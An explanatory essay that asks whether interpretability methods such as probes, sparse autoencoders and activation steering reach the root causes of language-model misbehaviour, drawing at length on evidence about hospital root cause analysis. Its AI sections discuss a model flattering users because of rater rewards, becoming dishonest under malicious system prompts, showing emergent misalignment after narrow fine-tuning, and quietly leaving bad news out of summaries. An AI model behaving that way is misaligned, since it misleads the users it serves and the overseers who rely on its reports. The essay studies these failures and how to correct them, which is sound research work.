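# Does concept-level diagnosis find the root causes of AI misbehavior, or only proximate symptoms?

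## What is concept-level diagnosis, and what would make a cause a root cause?

Concept-level diagnosis is a way of explaining why an AI language model misbehaved. An investigator examines the model's internal numbers at the moment of failure, picks out signals that appear to stand for human concepts such as danger or flattery, and names the ones that drove the output. The diagnosis usually comes with a remedy, because engineers can turn the same signals up or down while the model runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how to trace an output to its concepts, retrieve similar training data, and correct the behavior through the concept without retraining, in a model built by the company Guide Labs. Most failure analysis does not yet work this way. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) notes that analysts mostly study a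 model's inputs, outputs and responses to small changes, and that interpretability work on realistic failures is scarce.

Engineers developed root cause analysis (RCA) to study industrial accidents. It is a structured investigation after an incident that looks for underlying causes and recommends actions. Medicine adopted it in the mid-1990s, according to *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* (Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues, 2012). Hospitals have since learned that investigators can name a cause, act on it and still see the same harm return. Whether concept-level diagnosis has the same weakness depends on what a "concept" is inside a model and what people mean by "root".

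### Layers, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list. In simplified form, leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

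Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward part transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer adds. Training sets them, and they stay the same across prompts, whereas the model computes its activations anew on every run. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It moves the weights a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error on those examples (new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviors and the activations to the path one run takes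 through it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, while steering deflects the path by changing activations and leaving the weights alone. When the engineer switches steering off, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

### Where concept directions come from

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers give a point on a plane, and the same geometry applies to real activations, which have thousands. A concept direction is a direction in this space that researchers take to represent a concept. This assumes that models represent many concepts roughly linearly, so that moving further along a flattery direction, for example, means more flattery. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on a weak version of this assumption, that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful, and they concede that it may fail for some concepts, layers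 or models.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take a difference of means. The researcher records the activations at one layer for a set of prompts with the concept and a set without it, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. For flattery, if the flattering set averages (5, 5) and the plain set averages (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly flattery is present in a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the corresponding number in v and adds the products. The plain average scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the flattering average scores 7.

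This recipe only finds concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead. It exists because of superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by packing them into nearly perpendicular directions, so that, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, smaller network that engineers train on the activations of a finished model. It first expands an activation x into a much longer list a, and then rebuilds x from a:

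a = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and the W's and b's are the SAE's own weights. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total size of the entries in a, which pushes most of them toward zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Each row of W_dec is one learned direction, called a latent, and the matching entry of a gives its strength on the current token. The labels come after training, for example from the vocabulary tokens that a latent promotes. A label is therefore an interpretation of what the SAE found, and Madsen and colleagues warn that a latent can help to rebuild an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation.

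A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "this statement is false", from an activation. The weights of a linear probe define a direction. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe probing as a way to rank candidate locations, which researchers then usually check by intervening on them.

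Concept bottleneck models instead build the concepts in. In the original design, the model maps an input to a layer of labeled concepts and computes its answer from those concepts alone. Since no fixed list of concepts captures everything in a text, later versions add an unlabeled channel for the rest. Guide Labs applied the idea to language at scale in its model Steerling-8B. The company labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and placed the concept module between the stack of layers and the final scoring step. The final scores break down exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so we can tell whether a concept affected the score. But this breakdown covers only the last step and does not explain why the earlier layers activated a given concept.

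### Steering, with numbers

All steering along a direction follows one formula:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

The common forms differ in how the engineer chooses the strength. Adding uses a constant, positive to amplify the concept and negative to suppress it. Projecting out uses the negative of the current reading, which brings the reading to zero. Fixing uses the target value minus the current reading, so the new reading always equals the target.

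In this example, the flattery direction is (0.6, 0.8). On prompt A, where the model is about to flatter, the activation is (6, 3) and the reading is 6. On prompt B, an ordinary prompt, the activation is the average, (2, 1), and the reading is 2.

| Form of steering | Strength on A | A becomes | New reading | Strength on B | B becomes | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, strength −4 | −4 | (3.6, −0.2) | 2 | −4 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
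| Projecting out | −6 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Fixing at 2 | −4 | (3.6, −0.2) | 2 | 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |

The first entry comes from adding −4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−2.4, −3.2), to (6, 3), which gives (3.6, −0.2). Adding and fixing give the same result on prompt A, but on prompt B adding lowers a harmless activation's reading to −2, well below the plain average, while fixing leaves it unchanged. Projecting out removes even the ordinary amount of the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that methods that take the activation's current projection into account recover a desired trait about as well as a uniform push and do less damage to the model's capabilities.

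None of the three forms changes the part of the activation perpendicular to v. If the model also represents some of its tendency to flatter there, steering along v will miss it.

### Proximate and root causes

NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) uses a blown fuse to distinguish the levels of cause. When the lights go out, the proximate cause is the blown fuse, which somebody can replace. An intermediate cause is a short in a wire, which somebody can repair. But if the wire shorted because the maintenance budget was too small, the budget is the root cause, and other neglected systems are likely to fail too.

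NASA defines a proximate cause as an event or condition that occurs immediately before the bad outcome and whose removal would have prevented it. It defines a root cause as a factor that contributed to or created the proximate cause and whose removal would also have prevented the outcome. Because removing either kind of cause would prevent the outcome, an experiment in which removing a factor makes the failure disappear shows that the factor is a cause, but not which kind.

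The healthcare literature distinguishes root causes from proximate causes by whether correcting them prevents recurrence. Khorsandi and colleagues take from it the definition of a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* uses nearly the same wording, that correcting root causes should keep the problem from recurring. Broward Health's *Glossary of Terms*, a hospital training document, defines a proximate cause as the "superficial or obvious cause", and treating it may bring short-term improvement without preventing recurrence.

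On this definition, "root" is a claim about the future. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing insulin administration safety in inpatient care*, show how investigators make such a claim in practice. After 26 insulin errors at a Chinese hospital, their team listed proximal causes, such as nurses' inadequate checking, and then kept asking why. A factor counted as a root cause only if the answer to each of these questions was no:

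1. Without the cause, would the problem still occur?
2. After its correction, could the problem recur from the same cause?
3. After its correction, could a similar situation arise?

The first question concerns the past incident, while the other two require forecasts, which the team could make only by judgment at the time of the investigation. That judgment did not cleanly separate proximal causes from root causes, since the team listed the lack of a system for managing insulin that patients bring with them as both. Only follow-up can show whether the forecasts were right, so *How to perform a root cause analysis* treats measuring the intervention's outcome as part of judging whether the analysis succeeded.

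The singular "root cause" is also misleading because it implies that an incident has only one cause. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. Investigators found 17 distinct errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number. Khorsandi and colleagues call the term a misnomer because nearly all incidents have many causes. In *Root Cause?*, Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) add that remote causes can matter as much as proximate ones.

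### The chain from training to output

A misbehaving model has a causal chain of its own:

training data and rewards → weights → concept active on this prompt → output

Suppose an assistant praises a user's faulty business plan. During training, human raters gave higher scores to agreeable answers, and those scores shaped the weights. When the user presents the plan, the weights and the prompt together produce an activation with a high flattery reading, which later layers turn into praise. The prompt is a separate cause, and the raters' scores had causes of their own. Under NASA's method, investigators keep asking why until they reach organizational factors or run out of data. Here, that would lead to whoever decided how the raters should score.

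Steering acts on the third link. On every run, it changes the activation after the weights have produced it and before the later layers use it. It leaves the raters' scores and the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning acts on the second link. Changing the data or the rewards acts on the first, but takes effect only when somebody trains the model again. The Guide Labs loop retrieves training data related to a bad output, but it still makes its correction at the concept.

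The flattery concept in this example is a real cause, because suppressing it stops the praise and restoring it brings the praise back. It is also the last labeled step before the output, which is consistent with its being a real cause. Ostermann and colleagues caution that changing a behavior does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning behind it.

Applied to the concept, the insulin team's first question is whether this answer would still have been flattering without the flattery signal. Researchers can test this in minutes by steering. The other two questions take longer and require new prompts and other kinds of failure.

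### Deep cause or late sign

Some researchers regard a concept shared by many failures as a deep cause and a good place to intervene. In hospitals, root cause analysis can uncover common root causes behind accidents that look unrelated, such as a variety of serious events that all happen at shift change, according to *Chapter 5. Root Cause Analysis*, a review of the method for patient safety. A shared concept direction might play the same part in a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used malicious system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to make two open models dishonest or dismissive. Steering restored the desired behavior, and a single honesty direction worked well beyond the task it was derived from. The paper calls the result a "source-agnostic runtime correction layer".

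The healthcare definition does not require a root cause to come early in the causal chain. If permanently suppressing one concept in every deployment prevented the same failure and similar ones, that concept would qualify as a root cause even if it came late in the chain.

The opposing view is that the concept is only a symptom of an earlier cause. Its supporters can argue that a "source-agnostic" correction, one that works whatever the source of the misbehavior, leaves that source in place. They can also point to research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that appears after developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and used the difference as a steering direction. Steering with it produced misbehavior across unrelated tasks. This is good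 evidence that the direction can cause misbehavior, which supports the first camp. But the difference between the two models exists only because somebody fine-tuned one of them, which makes the fine-tuning the earlier cause.

For hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) also lists root causes that are mostly upstream: noise and bias in the training data, brittle memorization, and a tendency to learn shortcuts instead of robust reasoning. But it criticizes existing remedies for working on inputs and outputs and leaving the internal mechanisms alone. Whether an internal fix looks deep or shallow therefore depends partly on what it is compared with, since it goes deeper than an output filter but not as deep as a change in the training data.

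A late fix can be useful either way. *Root Cause Analysis in Health Care* (2017), a Joint Commission Resources manual for US hospitals, puts "immediate changes" at step 8, before the team has identified any root causes. Broward Health's glossary calls such measures risk containment and gives the example of pulling suspect drug stocks from the pharmacy shelves. Steering would count as risk containment. Whether it can be more than that depends largely on what "similar" means in the definition. Suppressing a concept has a good chance of preventing similar failures if those are the failures in which the same concept is active, but a smaller chance if they are all the failures that the same training produced. For example, the raters who rewarded agreeable answers may also have taught the assistant to leave bad news out of its summaries, and it could do that while the flattery reading stayed at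 its ordinary level.

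## Has root cause analysis in hospitals stopped harm from recurring?

In healthcare, to call a factor a root cause is to predict that correcting it will prevent the same harm from recurring. Hospitals have made such predictions since the 1990s, but there is little evidence of how many came true. Researchers have looked closely at what hospital investigators recommend, but much less often at what happened to later patients.

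### From incident to action plan

Two American institutions made root cause analysis (RCA) routine in hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has required them since 1997 to investigate sentinel events, incidents that seriously harm a patient or risk doing so, with RCA. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, began its patient safety program in 1998 and introduced a new RCA system in 2000, according to *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002). Safety managers at each VA hospital score events by severity and likely frequency, and an RCA team investigates the most serious.

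The Joint Commission's requirement led many hospitals to treat RCA as paperwork for accreditation, according to *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025). In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation relaunched the method as "Root Cause Analysis and Action", or RCA2, with more emphasis on what hospitals do after finding the causes.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the investigation procedure at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State, along with a case that shows how an ordinary investigation runs. During an operation, the count of surgical items came out wrong, so the staff took an X-ray of the patient's abdomen. The image did not cover the whole abdomen, and whoever read it did not see the sponge that was still inside the patient.

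State rules required the hospital to report such an event and to complete an RCA within 30 to 60 days. A member of the hospital's quality office led a team of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from each discipline involved. The team met once or twice, usually interviewed the people who had been there, and settled the final wording by email and phone. It then chose one of four verdicts, ranging from "standard of care met, no action needed" to a failure attributed to either systems or an individual practitioner. The report went to two safety committees, one of them part of the hospital's board, and to the state database.

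In the sponge case, the action plan asked the surgeon and the radiologist to decide together which area the X-ray should cover. This was a sensible fix for the last step that failed, but it did not address how the sponge was left behind. After another sponge was left behind, the team concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written", named human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasizing the policy at staff meetings.

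Procedures vary widely between hospitals. When a child died unexpectedly during childbirth at a Norwegian hospital in 2021, three quality specialists and three physicians investigated under a written mandate stating what the clinic's manager wanted to know. They also interviewed the parents, which they found unfamiliar and difficult, according to *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* (Liepelt, Sundal and Kirchhoff, 2026). *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eleven studies of hospital investigations and found that teams spent from 3 to 90 hours on each investigation. None of the studies described a specific method for deriving recommendations from the causes.

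### What the investigators recommend

Kellogg and colleagues examined all 302 RCAs that the New York hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Their abstract gives 731 proposed solutions, of which 20% were training, 19.6% were process changes and 15.2% were reinforcement of existing policy. The body of the paper gives 499, which is consistent with its average of 4.7 solutions for each of the 106 RCAs that proposed any. Lea and colleagues also use 499. The three most common types are in the same order in the abstract and the body.

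The study is well known mainly for finding that the same kinds of harm kept happening. Surgeons at the hospital left objects in patients throughout the eight years, although a team investigated every case. Medication errors and wrong-site operations also recurred. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality and type of the solutions, which is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects its surgeons would have left behind without the investigations. Also, 196 of the 302 investigations proposed no solution, so some of the repeats may have followed an investigation that changed nothing. Those repeats would count against the hospital's use of RCA but would not show whether the fixes worked.

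A larger study found similar recommendations in another health system. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covered all 214 RCA reports on serious events from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes between October 2016 and September 2018. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned medication errors that could have led to death or permanent harm, and another 29 concerned instruments or other material left in patients. The reports named 504 root causes. The reviewers traced 249 (49%) to systems, 233 (46%) to staff behavior and 22 (4%) to patients. The most common type, with 152 cases, was staff not following a policy or guideline.

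The hospitals' investigators drew 760 recommendations from these causes. Kwok and colleagues graded them with the action hierarchy, the patient-safety ranking in which changes to buildings or equipment count as strong and appeals to staff count as weak. They rated 18 recommendations (2%) strong, 116 (15%) medium and 626 (82%) weak. Training and education made up 466 of the 760. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, and the investigators listed unclear spoken communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as one root cause. They did not explain in their report what had been unclear, and for this cause they recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

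Lea and colleagues pooled 4,579 recommendations from ten of their eleven studies. They could place 3,262 in the action hierarchy, and only 223 of those (6.8%) counted as strong. Another 656 were too vague to classify. The pooled data show that the pattern extends well beyond the New York and Hong Kong studies, but they include both studies' recommendations, so they do not independently confirm either one.

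All of these figures describe planned actions. A "weak" rating is a prediction that an action is unlikely to last, and Lea and colleagues point out that the hierarchies came largely from outside healthcare and have had little empirical testing within it. The Hong Kong study did not measure outcomes, so its 82% is not the share of fixes that failed.

### What happened afterwards

Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) made the broadest attempt to answer this question directly in their systematic review, *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety*. They searched three databases for articles published up to December 2018 and kept 21. Only two established, to some extent, that root cause analysis (RCA) had improved patient safety. Ten identified the recommendations it produces as the method's main weakness. They conclude that RCA is useful for identifying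 the immediate and remote causes of incidents, but not for putting effective preventive measures in place.

Two out of 21 is not a success rate of about 10%, because the review also included studies that could not have shown a fall in harm even if there had been one. Some were about whether professionals consider RCA feasible, and some had samples consisting of audits or interviews with staff.

A later review, *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022), was much more favorable. It collected ten retrospective studies of changes that VA hospitals had made on the recommendation of an RCA, and all ten reported improvement. However, the studies measured effectiveness in different ways, and Shah and colleagues ask future researchers to use quantitative patient outcomes. Hospitals may also be more likely to write up changes that went well, which would help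 explain the unanimous result. The two reviews are compatible if VA hospitals had some real successes and most other hospitals never checked whether their changes worked.

Hospital managers rated the actions taken after RCAs very favorably. *Root cause analysis of ICU adverse events in the Veterans Health Administration* (Corwin, Mills and Shanawani, 2017) studied RCAs from VA intensive care units over two years. According to Lea and colleagues, local managers rated 47.4% of the 277 actions their hospitals had carried out as "much better", 37.0% as "better", 7.4% as "same" and none as "worse". The remaining 8.2% had no report or measurement.

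These ratings are weak evidence that harm stopped recurring. The managers were judging changes at their own hospitals, and a rating of "better" is not a count of later incidents. Hospitals also investigate just after something has gone badly wrong, and rare events usually don't recur in the next few months whatever anyone does, which can make an action look effective. It is also a little hard to believe that none of the 277 changes to busy intensive care units made anything worse. Some of the ratings presumably rest on measurements, since the survey had a separate category for actions without any, but we can't tell from the percentages what the managers measured.

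According to PSNet, a 2013 study also found that VA facilities that performed fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more. This could mean that RCA works, or equally that well-run hospitals both investigate more and harm fewer patients.

### Two cases with a count

The best evidence that an RCA-derived fix can last comes from psychiatric wards. VA staff reviewed RCA reports on inpatient suicides and found that features of the building came up repeatedly, especially anchor points for hanging. They wrote a checklist for finding and removing such hazards, and from November 2007 the VA required every hospital with a ward for actively suicidal patients to go through it every three months.

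Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, counted suicides on VA mental health units over 16 years. They found 24 before the checklist was introduced and five afterwards, with only one in the last five years of the study. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. The study did the kind of follow-up that the definition of a root cause requires, because it counted the same harm for years after the fix, in more than 150 hospitals.

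The yearly figures make the result less clear-cut. The rate was already falling before the checklist became mandatory, from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007. A straight line through the seven yearly rates from 2001 to 2007, extended to 2015 and stopped at zero, gives an average of 0.75 for the later period, almost exactly the actual figure. A straight line is a harsh assumption, because it implies that suicides would have stopped altogether by 2013. If the rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year, about 12%, there would have been roughly ten suicides after 2007 instead of five. So the checklist may have halved the number of suicides that would otherwise have occurred, or it may have done very little, and there were too few deaths to tell which.

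Hospitals outside the VA provide a rough comparison group. An earlier VA study of the same checklist, which the VA National Center for Patient Safety summarizes, found that inpatient suicides fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. Its starting rate is well below the 4.2 in the later paper. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, in *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, puts that reduction at 62%, compared with an estimated 21% in non-VA hospitals. If the estimate is sound, the general decline in inpatient suicide explains only part of the VA's improvement.

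Watts and colleagues also caution that the patients admitted may have changed over the years, and that some suicides may have happened in the weeks after discharge instead, when the hospital would no longer count them. Their count came from the RCA database, so fewer completed RCAs could have lowered it. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the number of completed RCAs in the VA fell by 18% between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, while incident reports rose by 7%. But the VA requires an RCA for every inpatient suicide, and an 18% drop in RCAs could not account for a fall of more than 80% in deaths.

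The UK's experience is some reason to be cautious about relying on the same approach elsewhere. *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm* (2025) notes that prevention on psychiatric wards has focused on the physical environment and on restricting patients, and that inpatient suicide rates in the UK have not changed since 2016. But British wards may have removed most of the obvious hazards before then, in which case the flat rate would be weak evidence about whether removing them worked.

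The other case is incorrect surgery, which means operating on the wrong patient, side or site, performing the wrong procedure, or using the wrong implant. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) covers VA reports through 2017. The rate of the most serious events in operating rooms fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures over 17 years, but the rate of all reported events there rose from 0.4 per 10,000 procedures in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017.

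Much of the rise came from a change in reporting. In 2010 the VA introduced a new notification system that clearly required surgeons to report implanting an expired lens. Hospitals then reported 52 such cases, out of 277 incorrect procedures of all kinds in and outside the operating room. Without the expired lenses, the later operating-room rate would be slightly below 0.4, about where it had been before. So the overall rate probably did not get worse, but it also does not clearly show that incorrect surgery became less common.

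The fall in serious events is more encouraging and is statistically significant, but each hospital scored the harm itself and may have applied the scale differently from the others. At the same time, the VA revised its surgical policies, issued safety alerts and discussed every reported case with surgical leaders each quarter. Even if these measures and the RCAs together reduced serious harm, we cannot tell from the study how much the individual RCAs contributed. Neily and colleagues write that telling people to follow the policy is not enough.

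### Why the evidence is so hard to read

A large part of the problem is that these errors are rare. At the VA's recent rate of 0.53 incorrect procedures per 10,000, a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year should expect about one every two years. If the hospital investigates an error and changes its routine in a way that has no effect, it still has about a 35% chance of going the next two years without another. If the change halves the risk, the chance is about 59%. Two years without an error will therefore look like success to the people who made the change, but it is only weak evidence that the change worked. A single repeat doesn't prove that the change failed either, because even a change that halves the risk leaves a 41% chance of at least one more error in that time.

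The VA studies show that pooling data from many hospitals solves the problem of small numbers, but pooling does not provide a control group. Once the Joint Commission required RCA at the hospitals it accredits, researchers could no longer easily find similar hospitals that didn't use it. Kellogg and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no trial had tested either the RCA process or its proposed solutions. A health system could run a trial without withholding investigations from any hospital. It could introduce the recommended change at some hospitals a year before the others and compare event rates in the meantime, although it would need very many hospitals to study very rare events.

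Incident counts are also unreliable. Lea and colleagues note that reporting systems pick up only a minority of incidents, so a hospital that encourages its staff to report may seem to be getting more dangerous. None of their eleven studies gave comprehensive figures on recurrence, though eight described preventing it as a purpose of the recommendations.

Critics of RCA also point to overall rates of harm. Kellogg and colleagues cite reports that the rate of adverse events has stayed essentially the same despite more than 15 years of effort, and *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024) makes the same observation about sentinel events. The lack of improvement is discouraging given how many hospitals use RCA, but it is a poor test of the method, because hospitals investigate only a fraction of adverse events this way and because better reporting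 or sicker patients could hide an improvement.

Research since 2024 has not filled the gap. *Grading recommendations* cites a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety confirmed that sentinel events recur at their hospitals. *Improved quality of recommendations after sentinel event analysis* (2025) tested whether training helps people write better recommendations, not whether patients come to less harm. In *Investigating the investigations* (2026), senior healthcare leaders describe the same problem returning within six months of an investigation. One of them said, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference." These accounts are good evidence that harm often recurs after an RCA and that hospitals often fail to follow up, but they don't show how much harm would have recurred without the RCA.

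Nobody has shown that RCA, as hospitals generally practice it, prevents recurrence, or that it cannot. Experience in the VA's psychiatric wards suggests that RCA sometimes prevents recurrence when the investigation leads to a physical change and someone keeps checking that the change is still in place.

Martín-Delgado and colleagues also concluded that RCA is good at finding causes. The missing follow-up weakens that conclusion too, because only follow-up can confirm that a cause was a root cause. Kwok and colleagues sorted Hong Kong's 504 root causes by type, but they had no outcome data to show whether correcting any of them had prevented another incident.

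## Why do hospital fixes fail, and what tests does that suggest for models?

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation at a large hospital in which a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The staff noticed soon afterwards, and a second operation corrected the mistake. The hospital's investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the operating room, an assistant had brought a second, wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital introduced a new protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility for choosing the lens, along with a training program, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in a different patient.

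A single repeat is weak evidence about the error rate, but it shows how the new protocol could fail. The protocol relied on the surgeon to choose correctly, and the surgeon chose incorrectly. None of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a wrong lens out of the room.

### How investigations go wrong

Peerally and colleagues describe eight problems with root cause analysis (RCA) in healthcare, starting with its name, which misleadingly implies a single cause. Popular techniques also push investigators toward a single cause. Timelines and the "five whys", in which investigators repeatedly ask why, tend to produce a story where each event leads to the next. In the lens case, the story would run from the assistant's lens through the failed check to the operation. It would leave out whatever made it normal for two people to fetch lenses separately.

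Investigators also tend to stop too early. Hospitals usually investigate themselves, using local staff instead of professional accident investigators. These staff work to a deadline and have to get along with their colleagues and managers afterwards. According to Peerally and colleagues, they may end the analysis at a cause of "mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the organization thinks it cannot do anything about. Some causes really are outside the hospital's control. If a supplier's packaging makes two drugs easy to confuse, the hospital cannot redesign it, so its investigators may treat the mix-up as a failure of the hospital's own checks.

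An independent team's findings would depend on its method even if it had plenty of time. Accident researchers call this "what you look for is what you find". Every investigation manual rests on some model of how accidents happen and which factors matter, such as people, technology, organization and information. Investigators who follow the manual look for those factors, so they find causes of those kinds, and these usually become the list of things to fix. But *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) argues that the remedies investigators recommend also depend on considerations other than the accident's causes.

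A team that finds the right causes can still choose a poor fix, and hospitals carry out only 45 to 70% of the fixes that teams choose, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. Hospitals have little incentive to follow up, and under time pressure finishing the report easily becomes the goal. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of English hospital staff. Of the staff who had reported an incident, only 28% had received any feedback on the action taken, and 60% had noticed similar incidents since.

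### The action hierarchy

The usual remedy for weak fixes is the action hierarchy. The VA developed it in 2001 from a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) gives examples at each level:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing connectors that physically cannot join an intravenous line to the wrong device; powered sliding doors in place of revolving doors, to reduce falls |
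| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a high-risk dose independently; computer alerts for drug interactions; a checklist before the first incision |
| Weaker | A second person reviewing the first person's calculation; warning labels; training; a new policy |

The main criterion is how far an action relies on people remembering to do the right thing. A tired nurse can forget a policy, whereas a connector that doesn't fit the wrong socket prevents the mistake even if the nurse forgets. The ranking even separates two kinds of dose check. When two nurses calculate the dose separately, an error gets through only if both make it. A reviewer who checks someone else's calculation has already seen the answer and may just agree with it, which is presumably why review ranks lower.

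There is some evidence that stronger actions work better. In *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, Mills, Neily and colleagues reviewed VA investigations of medication errors from the 2004 fiscal year, which had led to 993 actions, and interviewed the hospitals about the results. Equipment improvements were associated with reports of better outcomes, as were alerts and forcing functions (designs that block the wrong action) in medication ordering. Training and education were associated with reports of worse outcomes. However, the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and they may have chosen training for problems that equipment couldn't solve. In that case, training would be associated with worse outcomes even if it did no harm.

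Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, doubt that such a ranking suits healthcare. They classified 42 safety measures planned by teams at four British hospitals, and 35 fell into the weakest class. Those 35 ranged from a noticeboard praising good performers to extra pharmacist hours and a trolley stocked for treating sepsis. They object that a ranking by type ignores how well designed a measure is and whether it fits the hazard. If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, for example, training may well help more than new equipment.

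An action's rank also depends on which hierarchy the rater uses. Liberati and colleagues used the worker-safety version, where standardizing a process counts as administrative and therefore weak, but the National Patient Safety Foundation lists it among the stronger actions. Bos, van der Laan and Dongelmans (2020), in *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare*, found 11 methods for ranking recommendations. They counted only one as validated, meaning that someone had tested whether it gives reproducible scores. Such a test does not show that the top-ranked actions prevent more harm.

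### Two attempts at reform

The National Patient Safety Foundation built the action hierarchy into RCA2, its 2015 revision of the method. Under RCA2, every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. "Human error" is not acceptable as a root cause, because if a well-trained person makes a mistake in ordinary working conditions, other people can make it too. Each action has a deadline and one person, not a committee, responsible for it. If the hospital's leaders reject an action, they should record why, so that the team can propose another.

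Each action also needs at least one measure. A process measure shows whether staff carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. For a new system to encourage hand cleaning, the foundation suggests observing 100 encounters between staff and patients over a week, with an expected compliance rate of 95%. The outcome measure might be a 20% drop in infections that spread through contact with staff. But the foundation accepts one measure of either kind for any one action, and a process measure can be as simple as a note that somebody carried out the action. A hospital could therefore meet the requirement for every action without counting harm, though the foundation advises using both kinds overall.

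Wolf, Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action*, tested a version of RCA2 at a seven-hospital health system in Virginia. Raters graded the actions from 44 investigations before the change and 13 after it, without knowing which period each action came from. The share of investigations with at least one strong action rose from 43% to 69%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.123 on Fisher's exact test). The number with two or more strong actions rose from 3 of 44 to 7 of 13. The same test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.0006, so the recommendations probably did get stronger. Wolf and colleagues also report no further errors from similar conditions once strong actions were in place. But such errors are rare and follow-up lasted little more than a year, so there might well have been none even if the actions had done nothing.

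Strong actions are also easier to recommend than to complete. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024) followed 148 corrective actions from 67 safety events at an academic medical center. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. Only 15 of the actions were strong, so staff completed about 11 strong actions across all 67 events.

England replaced its RCA-based system. Under the Serious Incident Framework of 2015, hospitals had to investigate every incident above a threshold of seriousness, usually with RCA. Interviews at six NHS organizations for *Closing investigations* (2025) suggest that the policy's emphasis on closing cases and on levels of harm often hindered learning. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* removed the threshold and became mandatory in autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, *The Patient Safety Incident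 Response 5 Years On*, 2026). Hospitals now have more freedom to choose what to investigate in depth, and investigators study how people, tasks, tools and surroundings interact instead of tracing one chain of events back to a root cause.

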